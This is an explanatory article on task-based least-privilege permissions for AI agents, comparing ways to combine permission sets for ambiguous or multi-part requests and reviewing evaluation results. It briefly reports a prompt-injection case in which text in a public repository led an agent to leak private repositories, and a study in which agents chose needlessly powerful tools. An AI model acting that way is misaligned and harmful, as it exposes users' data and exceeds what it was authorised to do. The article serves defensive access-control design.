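# Combining an AI agent's permissions when its task is ambiguous or has several parts

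## What are task-based permissions, and in what ways can a task be unclear?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or making a payment, to complete a task that a person has described in words. To act on other systems, the agent needs permissions, each of which is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading billing records. The set of permissions it receives for a task is its grant. With task-based permissions, the grant depends on what the task requires. For example, an agent that has to summarise one document receives the right to read that document and loses that right when it finishes. Some systems identify the task with a task classifier, a component that reads the request and predicts which task it is, or directly predicts which permissions it needs. When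 a request fits several tasks, or contains several, the system must turn several lists of permissions into one decision.

### Least privilege and the general-purpose agent

Task-based permissions apply the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included it among eight design principles for secure systems, which says that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave three reasons, on a page reproduced in Levchenko (2017), *CSE 127*. Limiting privileges limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

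The rule requires a definite job. An administrator can work out once what a payroll program needs, because the program does the same thing every month, but a general-purpose agent's needs change from task to task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. If the user signs in with an ordinary broad access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have stopped a reported attack, in which malicious text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. But the user's next task, repairing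 a failed build, requires writing code, which the narrow token doesn't allow. Any single set of permissions wide enough for all the agent's jobs will be wider than most of them need.

Excess permissions matter even without an attacker, because agents use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test covering 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

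Organisations usually limit access by job role, which is called role-based access control. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, points out that this gives an engineering agent summarising a help file the same permissions as one debugging a live failure. A follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), measured how much exposure narrower permissions remove, compared with an agent holding all fifteen permissions in a fictional company. Dangerous permissions counted for more. Limiting the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding a prediction of what each task needs raised the figure to 84.4%. The measure overstates the benefit of narrow permissions because it also counts those removed by mistake, but mistakes on 23 of the 100 test requests cannot account for a gap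 that large.

Noyan says organisations settled for role-based permissions for human employees because setting permissions task by task was infeasible. An agent's tasks, however, arrive as text that software can read.

### From workflow steps to written requests

The idea of attaching permissions to tasks dates from the early 1990s. Thomas and Sandhu (1993), in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control*, argued for moving past the standard view, in which access control concerns subjects (users and programs), objects (files and records) and rights. Their fuller model, which Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, set out four years later, calls the standard view passive. In it, the set of permissions P is a set of triples drawn from subjects S, objects O and actions A:

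P ⊆ S × O × A

If the triple is in the set, the access goes through, as often as the subject likes and whatever the state of the work. The task-based version adds two dimensions, a count of uses and validity U and an "authorization-step" AS:

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

An authorization-step is the software equivalent of a signature on a paper form. When Tom, a sales clerk, signs sales order 1208, his signature switches on certain permissions for a limited time. The step goes from dormant to invoked to valid, may be put on hold, and finally becomes invalid. Its permissions work only while it is valid, and each one switches off after a set number of uses. Thomas and Sandhu warned that without these controls, permissions come on too early or too late and probably stay on long after the task has ended.

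Agent designs keep the principle that permissions belong to a task and lapse with it, but they cannot keep the underlying assumption that the system knows what the task is. In a workflow, a designer has written the steps in advance. With an agent, Zhou and Zhang (2026) write in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the user typically specifies a goal and the agent selects the operations as it gathers information, and different routes to the same goal can touch different resources. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that planning steps, retrieved documents and delegation to other agents can all come between the request and the action that needs authorizing.

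Existing web standards do little to close the gap. OAuth, the protocol that lets a person authorize one application to act on their account with another, expresses permissions as "scopes". A scope can allow an agent to call a transfer function, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that it cannot limit the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. The IETF's draft standard *OAuth Mission* (2026) similarly notes that a scope expresses authority but not the task that the authority serves, and that it has no lifecycle of its own. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) still proposes building on OAuth, by translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

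Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, give a compact definition of what such a translation should produce. For a task t, call the permissions it needs N(t):

N(t) = {(s, x) : s is a tool that t needs, and x is an operation that t needs on s}

The agent receives this set at the start of the task and holds it only for the task's duration.

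### The look-up design and the direct-prediction design

Suppose a company's finance assistant receives the message "Sort out the Henderson invoice". The request has three candidate tasks, which are the readings that the classifier rates as reasonable. The user may want to know what the invoice is for, to have the company pay it, or to contest it, which means checking the contract and writing to Henderson.

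| Candidate task | Probability | Permissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the invoice | 0.5 | read_billing |
| Pay the invoice | 0.3 | read_billing, make_payment |
| Dispute the invoice | 0.2 | read_billing, read_contract, send_external_email |

In the look-up design, the system identifies the task and then reads the permissions from a table that someone has prepared. Fleming and colleagues describe this as the traditional form of task-based access control, with a fixed database that maps known tasks to permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an evaluation of task-limited credentials, uses such a table without a classifier to identify the task. The researchers supply the task, and a reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each one. The language model can neither write nor extend the list. The table's strength is that a person has checked every row. The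 wording of a request cannot add a permission to a row, although it can still lead a classifier to the wrong one.

The direct-prediction design has no table. Noyan's classifier takes the request and the agent's department and gives each of fifteen permissions a separate confidence score, and the system grants those that score above a threshold. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for delegating privileges among agents, places requests and descriptions of software functions in a shared numerical space, where similar meanings are close together. It then retrieves the privileges that match. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025) has the server that issues access tokens do the matching. Fleming and colleagues propose having a language model write the whole policy for tasks that no table covers.

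A look-up system keeps information about its uncertainty that a direct predictor loses. For the ambiguous Henderson message, a look-up system holds three possible tasks, each with a probability and a complete set of permissions. A direct predictor with perfectly accurate scores would return 1.0 for read_billing, 0.3 for make_payment, and 0.2 each for read_contract and send_external_email. These scores don't show that read_contract and send_external_email belong together, or that neither goes with make_payment. If one threshold applies to all permissions, setting it below 0.2 grants all four, which no reading of the message requires. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 grants the set for paying, and a higher one grants the set for explaining. No single threshold grants the set for disputing, because any threshold low enough to include read_contract also includes make_payment.

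### Over-grants and under-grants

Either design can err in two directions. If G is the grant and t* is the task the user really meant, then

over-grant = the permissions in G that are not in N(t*)

under-grant = the permissions in N(t*) that are not in G

If the task is to pay the invoice, granting all four permissions makes two over-grants, read_contract and send_external_email. Granting only read_billing makes one under-grant, make_payment. A single grant can contain both errors, as when the system grants the permissions for paying an invoice but the user wanted to dispute it. Noyan measures over-grants as overshoot, the share of requests on which the system grants at least one permission too many, and under-grants as undershoot, the share on which it grants at least one too few.

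An under-grant interrupts the work, so the user or the agent notices it at once, while an over-grant can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The 1975 page reproduced by Levchenko contains the same observation about a related principle, fail-safe defaults, which holds that a system should start from no access and identify the conditions for allowing it. A mistake in such a system tends to refuse legitimate access, which people detect quickly. A mistake in a system that lists what to forbid tends to allow illegitimate access, which can pass unnoticed in normal use. This is a reason to prefer under-grants when other things are equal. Often they are not, because an agent that cannot finish its work is of little use, and users who meet constant refusals have a strong incentive to ask for a broad grant.

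Both definitions also assume that the contents of N(t*) are settled, which is usually but not always true. A language model first labelled Noyan's requests, and a human expert then independently relabelled 60 of them. The two disagreed about at least one permission on 20 of the 60 requests, and two of those disagreements remained unresolved after review.

### Four kinds of unclear task

People use "unclear" for at least four different situations, and the literature on agent permissions does not always keep them apart.

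An ambiguous request, such as "Sort out the Henderson invoice," has one correct reading, but the system cannot determine which from the wording alone. The user knows what they meant and could clarify it with a single word.

A multi-label request contains several tasks, and the user wants all of them done. For example, "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" clearly asks for two things. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a larger case, in which a main agent must judge whether a reported change to a land boundary is justified. The main agent gives the satellite scenes to an image analyst, the positioning measurements to a survey analyst and the boundary definition to a legal analyst, each a separate agent. Older workflow models also handled such requests. In Thomas and Sandhu's example, a transfer of funds needs one authorization to withdraw and another to deposit. Their model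 lets a designer bundle the two into a "composite authorization" that becomes valid only when every essential step in it is valid. Multi-part requests are also harder to interpret correctly. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* reports that matching tasks to scopes has limits, particularly as the number of scopes grows.

A request may also match no known task. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a security agent that detects a new kind of threat and must isolate a compromised database, copy its outgoing traffic to a test environment for study and build a replacement from backup. No row in the table covers that. The system may fail to detect this gap, because a classifier that has to spread its probability over a fixed list of tasks will do so for any input, and the result can look like ordinary ambiguity or even confidence. If a system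 instead returns an empty list of candidates, "grant what every candidate needs", taken literally, grants every permission, because there is no candidate that doesn't need it, while "grant what any candidate needs" grants nothing. Implementers therefore have to test separately for requests that match no task before they combine any permissions.

Finally, a task may change during the work. Noyan describes an agent that starts by reading an alert in an issue tracker, learns from the ticket that it must inspect a code repository, and then has to run code to reproduce the fault. The first reading of the request was right, and a better classifier would not have helped, because the later needs emerged only during the work. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic feature of agents, whose plans are often incomplete when they receive their authority. The task in the invoice example can also change. The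 assistant sets out to explain the bill and finds that Henderson has charged twice for one delivery, and the user then tells it to dispute the charge.

A message can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, "Sort out the Henderson invoice and send me last month's statement" contains two tasks, one of them ambiguous.

### Why "or" and "and" need different rules

Ambiguous requests and multi-label requests are the easiest to confuse, because a classifier can return a list of tasks for both. *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014) distinguishes two ways to read a set. In the disjunctive reading, which fits an ambiguous request, the elements are mutually exclusive possibilities and the set expresses incomplete knowledge. In the conjunctive reading, which fits a multi-label request, the elements are parts of one object. Lecture slides from the BFA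 Society (2025) illustrate the disjunctive reading with a person whose nationality is known only to be Spanish, Portuguese or Italian, and the conjunctive reading with the set of languages a person speaks.

*Set-valued classification* (2021), an overview of methods that return several labels for one input, traces the crucial difference between ambiguous and multi-label cases to the process that generates the data. An ambiguous request has exactly one right task, so the probabilities of the possible tasks add up to 1, as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 do. In a multi-label request, each task has its own probability of being present, so "pay" and "dispute" can both have probabilities close to 1. Software for the multi-label case can be made to output a set for the ambiguous case, but according to the overview, it suits that purpose less well than methods designed for it.

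Which permissions are correct to grant depends on this distinction. The intersection of the three readings of "Sort out the Henderson invoice", meaning the permissions common to all three, is read_billing. Their union, meaning the permissions that at least one of them needs, is all four: read_billing, make_payment, read_contract and send_external_email. The two tasks in "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" have the same intersection and union.

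The two requests produce identical sets but call for different grants. In the multi-label request, the union is exactly what the work requires, and an agent with only read_billing could do neither half. In the ambiguous request, the union is too wide whatever the user meant, by three permissions if they wanted an explanation, two if they wanted to pay, and one if they wanted to dispute. A system that passes along a list of tasks without recording whether "or" or "and" joins them loses the information needed to choose the right grant. Even for the multi-label request, the union only describes what the whole job needs, which does not mean one agent should hold every permission at once. In the land-boundary case, each analyst worked with a narrower set.

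Designers can choose from three main rules. Under the intersection rule, the system grants only the permissions that every candidate task needs, which for the Henderson message means read_billing. Under the union rule, it grants every permission that at least one candidate task needs, here all four. Under the escalation rule, it withholds the permissions that only some candidate tasks need (make_payment, read_contract and send_external_email) and asks a person or a second checker whether to grant them.

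## How accurately can the permissions a task needs be predicted?

Every rule for combining permissions relies on a prediction of what the task needs, and published error rates for that prediction vary widely. In one evaluation, the best model chose the wrong set of permissions for 1% of tasks. In another, a model rejected only 1% of the necessary tools when each task required one, but it rejected at least one necessary tool in 78% of the tasks that required three. Error rates depend on how many permissions a task requires, how clearly the request indicates them, and how many options the system has to choose from.

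### Fifteen permissions in a fictional company

Noyan's dataset contains 600 requests that employees of TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments, might send to an agent. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy without seeing the list of fifteen permissions, so that the wording would not reveal the labels. It was told to vary the tone, include occasional typos and cover situations such as a production failure or the end of a quarter. In a separate call, a language model then labelled each request with the minimum permissions it required. Each permission corresponds to a credential that a real company could issue, such as a GitHub access token.

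Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that classifies text but does not write it, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. Noyan compared it mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that received the list of permissions and six worked examples, and used a simple word-counting system as a baseline.

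| Measure | Word counting | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an over-grant | 33% | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 43% | 21% | 11% |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.886 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, and recall is the share of needed permissions that the system granted. F1 combines the two:

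F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Noyan computes these scores for each of the fifteen permissions and averages them. The two language models tie on F1, but RoBERTa over-granted on 19 fewer tasks than Haiku and under-granted on 10 more. Noyan prefers RoBERTa as a security gate because an under-grant gives an attacker nothing to use, but recommends Haiku where avoiding interruptions to work matters more.

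Noyan also concludes that the classifier does not have to grow along with the agent it supervises, since a small model matched a "frontier model". That frontier model was Haiku, the smallest in Anthropic's range, so the comparison is weaker than the phrase suggests. The experiment does not show whether a larger model would make fewer errors of both kinds.

### Thresholds that depend on risk

In most of Noyan's settings, the confidence score a permission must reach depends on its risk. Noyan rates four permissions as high-risk (including reading the company database), eight as medium-risk and three as low-risk (including reading an uploaded file). With thresholds of 0.7 for high risk, 0.5 for medium and 0.3 for low, a score of 0.6 is enough for a medium-risk or low-risk permission but not for a high-risk one.

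Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Under-grants had to affect fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Noyan tried six settings with each model.

| Thresholds (high/medium/low risk) | RoBERTa precision | RoBERTa under-grants | Haiku precision | Haiku under-grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for all | 0.898 | 22% | 0.848 | 11% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.941 | 27% | 0.895 | 22% |
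| 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 0.897 | 21% | 0.842 | 11% |
| 0.6/0.4/0.2 | 0.885 | 18% | 0.816 | 11% |
| 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 0.832 | 16% | 0.697 | 10% |
| 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 0.915 | 21% | 0.865 | 14% |

No setting met the standard with either model. RoBERTa reached the required precision twice, but it under-granted on 21% and 27% of tasks. Haiku came closest to the required under-grant rate at its loosest setting, where its precision fell to 0.697. Moving a threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and a later section discusses how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

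Noyan calculated that replacing the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of approved cases would raise precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and cut under-grants from 21% to 18%. Noyan infers that the remaining errors come mainly from permissions that are too coarse. For example, a single permission covers reading both harmless and confidential data in the database, and it accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's over-grants. Splitting it by sensitivity might help, though nobody has tested this on the dataset. Coarse permissions explain the under-grants less well, because those were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

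### What 100 test tasks can show

With only 100 test tasks, chance affects every one of these percentages. If a fraction p of n tasks has an error, the standard error of that fraction is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For RoBERTa's under-grants, p is 0.21 and n is 100, so the standard error is about 0.041. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The range for Haiku's under-grants is 5% to 17%. For over-grants, the ranges are 15% to 31% for RoBERTa and 32% to 52% for Haiku.

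RoBERTa's advantage on over-grants is fairly secure, because the 19-point difference has an interval of roughly 6 to 32 points. Haiku's advantage on under-grants is less certain, because the interval around the 10-point difference runs from just below zero to 20. These calculations treat the two results as independent samples, but both models received the same 100 requests, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Haiku's 11% under-grant rate is statistically consistent with meeting the 10% limit, while RoBERTa's 21% is clearly above it. The improvement from the email list amounts to three tasks.

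Errors in the labels add uncertainty that the formula leaves out. Noyan's human expert and the labelling model made 688 individual decisions about 60 requests. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.917 before they resolved their differences and 0.967 afterwards. Before that review, they disagreed on at least one decision in a third of the requests. RoBERTa made a mistake on a similar share of the test requests, between 23% and 44% depending on how often its two kinds of error occurred in the same request.

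People also find it harder to judge how necessary a permission is than whether to allow it. For *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, three experts assessed 24 permission requests. They agreed more on whether to allow a request (kappa 0.869) than on how necessary the permission was (kappa 0.574). In the one disputed case, the agent had to look up a contact and the app asked for access to phone calls. The lookup does not strictly need that access, but contact apps commonly include it.

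Noyan's training and test requests come from the same six departments of one invented company. The classifier may have learned what each department usually needs, and its accuracy in a new department is unknown. All the requests are legitimate, so the error rates apply to ordinary use, not to attacks.

### What ceilings and forbidden combinations add

Noyan's design grants a permission only when three controls all allow it. The first is the classifier. The second is a ceiling for each department, a fixed upper limit on what its agents may receive. The third is a set of rules that removes forbidden combinations, which are permissions that are acceptable separately but not together. This is an intersection of three controls applied to one request, so it differs from the intersection rule for several candidate tasks.

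Noyan measures exposure by weighting each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all fifteen permissions carries 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points. The role ceiling alone removes 27.9% of this exposure, the classifier alone removes 84.2%, and both together remove 84.4%.

The ceiling's extra 0.2 percentage points came from two tasks where it removed a permission the task needed. It therefore added nothing useful to this classifier on ordinary requests. The ceiling is meant to limit the damage when the classifier is badly wrong or someone has manipulated it.

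These shares also count permissions withheld by mistake, so the permissions that remain are more informative. The role ceiling leaves an average of 22.35 points of weighted permissions per task, and the classifier leaves 4.89, of which 0.53 are over-grants. The task therefore needs about nine-tenths of the weighted permissions that the classifier grants.

Noyan wrote three rules forbidding certain combinations of permissions, meant to keep an agent from reading private or untrusted material and then sending data out. If an agent can read the database, the first rule removes its permission to make web requests and the second removes its permission to send external email. If an agent can read uploaded files, the third rule removes its permission to make web requests. Departments whose normal work requires one of the first two combinations are exempt from the rule against it.

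With RoBERTa, the rules changed nothing at any of the six settings, because the classifier never predicted a forbidden pair outside the exempt departments. Without the exemptions, the rules affected seven tasks and removed a correctly predicted permission in six of them. Under-grants rose from 23% to 28%.

Without the classifier, the agent receives every permission under its department's ceiling, so the rules now have something to remove. They reduced the weighted ceilings of three departments by between 11.5% and 13.6%. They also blocked legitimate work, stopping 6.0% of tasks in Engineering, 22.2% in Security and 31.1% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair that caused the block. For example, every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so the third rule removed web requests from 28 Data and Analytics tasks that did not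 need to read an uploaded file.

Noyan suggests enforcing such rules during the work instead, so that the system blocks one permission of a pair only if the agent has already used the other. This would have spared the 56 tasks in principle, but Noyan has not tested it. The union rule can run into the same problem, because the combined permissions of several candidate tasks, like a ceiling, can contain a forbidden pair that no single task needs. A rule that checks the whole set in advance may then remove the permission the real task needs.

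### Judging one tool at a time

Noyan's classifier predicts the whole grant before work starts. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested a system that decides on each tool separately. When the agent asks for a tool, the server that issues access tokens compares the tool's name and description with the user's original request. A trusted intermediary passes on that request, so the agent cannot rewrite it to justify more access.

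To test this, El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA from twelve public collections of tools, including those for GitHub and Wikipedia. They drew sets of one, two or three tools from the same collection and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write tasks that required each set without asking for the tools outright, producing 1,056 tasks for each set size. They then added requests for tools that the tasks did not need. In 80% of these requests, the wrong tool came from the same collection as the right one, which makes the mistake harder to spot. In the rest, it came from an unrelated collection.

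The first method had a model describe an ideal tool for the task and then checked whether the requested tool was the closest match. On one-tool tasks it almost never approved a wrong tool, with a precision of 0.99, but it approved only 55% of the right ones. The second method asked GPT-4o whether the tool suited the task and did much better on one-tool tasks. The researchers used only this method for larger sets, and also ran it on tasks from Toucan, an existing public dataset.

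| Tools the task needs | Precision on ASTRA | Recall on ASTRA | Recall on Toucan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

El Helou and colleagues attribute the 29-point gap on three-tool tasks to wording. Toucan's tasks often read like a list of actions, each clearly pointing to one tool, while ASTRA's tasks require more inference. Everyday requests can be closer to ASTRA's. For example, an agent asked to "pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" needs to read a contract to handle the dispute, but the request doesn't mention one.

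### Why errors compound

Recall for individual tools understates how often a whole task fails, because a task can fail if even one of its tools is missing. Suppose a task needs k tools and the system approves each with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that it approves all of them is

r × r × … × r = r^k

For ASTRA's three-tool tasks, this is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.19, so about 81% of tasks would lack at least one tool. El Helou and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.78 for these tasks. That rate must refer to whole tasks, because the rate for individual tools is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. The reported 0.78 is slightly lower than the predicted 0.81, as expected if misses tend to occur together on the same difficult tasks.

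Multiplication explains only part of the decline. If recall had stayed at 0.99 for each tool, 97% of three-tool tasks would have received every permission they needed. But recall itself fell as the tasks became more complex, and multiplication magnified the fall. On Toucan, where recall fell less, the same calculation gives 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.64, so about one task in three would lack at least one permission.

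Over-grants accumulate in the same way. If the system wrongly grants each of m unneeded permissions with probability f, the chance of at least one over-grant is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If a task needs three of Noyan's fifteen permissions, a system that is right about each of the other twelve 98% of the time will over-grant on 1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22% of such tasks, close to RoBERTa's observed rate. The same formula shows how Noyan's two labellers could agree so well on single permissions and still differ on a third of requests. They made between eleven and twelve decisions per request, so a disagreement rate of about 3.5% per decision would produce that result.

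*Visual Authority Drift* (2026), a study of how the layout of permission screens affects agents' choices, defines least privilege across groups of permissions. An agent must choose the minimum in every group, and a correct choice in one group cannot make up for a wrong choice in another. To give 90% of tasks all the permissions they need, a system must have a recall of about 0.965 if each task needs three permissions and about 0.99 if each needs ten.

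Requests with several parts are therefore more likely to leave the agent without a permission it needs, even before the system applies any rule for combining permissions. The invoice request above needs four permissions, and at a recall of 0.82 for each, an agent would receive all four less than half the time.

### Results from newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of the best accuracy available now. *CAPMAS*, which reports a newer result on ASTRA's data, trains a small text encoder to rank all 1,217 tools by how well they match a request. The system grants up to a fixed number of the highest-ranked tools and stops earlier if the scores drop sharply. No request in the data needs more than three tools.

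| Maximum number of tools granted | Requests that receive every needed tool | Share of granted tools that are unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

With a limit of ten tools, nine requests in ten receive everything they need, but three-quarters of the tools the system grants are unnecessary. The researchers emphasise that the system grants only 0.47% of all the unneeded tools. Both figures describe the same result, which is about six unneeded tools per request. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those tools can do. Agents can narrow the grant further as they pass work along.

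These results do not show that the encoder is better than GPT-4o, because El Helou and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions about individual tools, while the encoder has to search the entire list. The encoder had also seen descriptions of all the tools during training. In a separate test on unseen tools, its share of complete grants fell from 90.9% to 83.5%. The same paper also reports results for a larger language model, GPT-oss-120B, which first chose relevant collections and then individual tools. It found every needed tool for 37.4% of requests and none for 53.0%.

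*SkillScope* (2026) reports better results on a narrower question. The system examines agent "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and uses language models such as GPT-5.1 to decide whether an action exceeds what a task requires. Its precision was 93.5%. Its recall was 93.1%, so it missed about 7% of the excessive actions. These figures are again for single actions, and a task with many actions has more chances for error.

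*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* presents 120 tasks in which a model must set all of an agent's permissions by specifying which files the agent may read, change or run. According to a summary of the findings in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), leading models can still withhold access that a task needs while granting access that it does not.

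Even the latest models have trouble telling authorized requests from unauthorized ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) contains 100 tasks, each with an authorized and an unauthorized version, and an agent succeeds at a task only if it handles both correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 59.8% of tasks and Gemini 4 Neon on 59.3%, while seven of the eleven configurations tested scored below 32%. Predicting permissions is a related but different problem, though an agent that struggles to recognise authorized requests is poorly suited to setting its own limits.

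### Choosing from prewritten policies

The best results come from a system that gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to restrict agents that operate a web browser. A website's developers, or another trusted party, write a library of policies in advance. One policy might allow an agent to view a shopping cart, and another to place an order below a set price. Given a request, a language model identifies the websites the task involves, then selects the smallest set of policies that allows the agent to complete the task on each one. The user reviews the selection before it takes effect.

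Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 tasks: 149 for shopping sites, 36 for travel sites and 24 for sites that host software projects. GPT-5.1 chose exactly the right set of policies for 96% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 98% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 99%. All three models scored above 94% in every category. A single missing or surplus policy makes the whole answer wrong, so these figures already account for errors compounding across policies.

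These results are still not directly comparable with Noyan's or ASTRA's. The models were newer than GPT-4o, and each choice involved the policies of one website. The tasks were also unusually clear, because the researchers rewrote vague requests from an existing benchmark. One request had originally asked for a "striped off-shoulder top" and the price at checkout. The new version gave the brand and size and told the agent to check out if the total was below $50. Two researchers labelled the tasks independently and settled disagreements by revising tasks and policies. Some categories are also small, so Claude's perfect score on 36 travel tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%.

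Some policies also need a value, such as a spending limit. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed values, the models got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. The usual mistake was to leave out a value that the request only implied.

Meng and colleagues describe some selections that were too broad and others that were too narrow, but give no counts for either. If a user asks to create a project on GitHub, for example, a model might also select policies for optional steps the user never mentioned, such as adding a first file. In a case where the selection was too narrow, the request was to create a board called "Summer Styles" on a shopping site and rename it. The model selected the policy for creating the board but not the one for renaming it. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to focus on the most prominent part of an instruction, which is a particular risk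 for multi-label requests.

Another type of error is confusion between similar objects. When asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist, a model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart up to a price limit. This is both an over-grant and an under-grant by the measures used here.

CELLMATE refuses requests that are too vague. For example, it grants no permissions for "Purchase a coffee maker" because the request names no website. In a separate test of requests that named no site, the models correctly returned an empty list 96% to 99% of the time. When they failed, they usually mistook a word in the request for a website. For instance, they often returned sony.com for a request to post a question on the product page of a Sony television. The test shows that models can notice one specific piece of missing information when their instructions tell them to look for it.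 "Sort out the Henderson invoice" would be harder because it has no gap as obvious as a missing website.

### When the smallest grant is not unique

A system can select the smallest sufficient set of policies only if one exists. Meng and colleagues therefore require each site's policies to form a partial order, arguing that "least privilege" has no definite meaning without such an ordering. One policy ranks below another if the second allows every action the first allows. For example, a policy for orders up to $50 ranks below one for orders up to $100, so a task with a $50 budget should receive the $50 policy.

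A partial order alone does not guarantee a single smallest sufficient policy for a task, because two policies can be incomparable. Suppose an accounting system offers only a clerk policy, which contains read_billing and make_payment, and an auditor policy, which contains read_billing and read_contract. An agent that has to explain the Henderson invoice needs only read_billing. Either policy is sufficient, and neither contains the other, so there are two minimal choices and no smallest one. To guarantee a unique answer, the policies that are sufficient for a task must include one that ranks below all the others. The designers could achieve that here by adding a policy that contains only read_billing.

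*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in real permission systems, including Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access Microsoft's online services. Ranking permissions by risk level does not reliably resolve it. For example, Microsoft's scale assigns the same level to a grant that reaches 355 functions and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Because of this problem, a benchmark with one correct answer per task may also count a reasonable alternative as a mistake.

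### Deliberately ambiguous requests

None of these evaluations compares the intersection, union and escalation rules on deliberately ambiguous requests, and no other published study seems to do so. Benchmark designers have good reason to avoid such requests, since they want one correct answer for each task. Meng and colleagues rewrote their ambiguous requests. *Beyond OAuth* uses cleaned-up task descriptions from an existing benchmark. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which tests whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, leaves out scenarios that reviewers discarded because the difference in privilege between the tools was ambiguous. Tu and Tu trained a small model to avoid excess access and raised its rate of safe success from 64% to 98%. Nearly all of the gains came in the first third of training, which they took as a sign that their tasks needed more variety, difficulty or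 ambiguity.

The nearest existing test is *FORTIS* (2026), which checks whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose the narrowest skill sufficient for a request. According to Tu and Tu, errors increased when requests were incomplete or loosely defined. But a model in this test has to name a single skill, so it cannot return several candidates for a rule to combine or ask the user which one they meant.

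A direct comparison would need requests with several plausible readings and a separate record of what each user intended. Researchers could then give every rule the same candidate tasks and count the over-grants and under-grants. They would also have to count the questions put to users, or the escalation rule would look better than it is. Surapani and colleagues similarly say that researchers should judge any least-privilege system by its false denials, delay and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

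## What do intersection and union each guarantee?

If the task the user meant is among the candidates, the intersection rule never over-grants and the union rule never under-grants. This follows from the rules' definitions, so it holds whatever the classifier's error rate. However, the intersection rule often under-grants, and the union rule often over-grants. The union rule can also merge several acceptable sets of permissions into one that a policy forbids.

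### Proof and worked example

Call the candidate tasks t₁ to tₙ. The intersection rule grants I and the union rule grants U:

I = N(t₁) ∩ N(t₂) ∩ … ∩ N(tₙ)

U = N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ)

Suppose the true task t* is one of the candidates. Any permission in I belongs to every candidate's set, so it belongs to N(t*). Any permission in N(t*) belongs to at least one candidate's set, so it belongs to U. Therefore

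I ⊆ N(t*) ⊆ U

The intersection contains nothing that t* does not need, and the union contains everything that it does.

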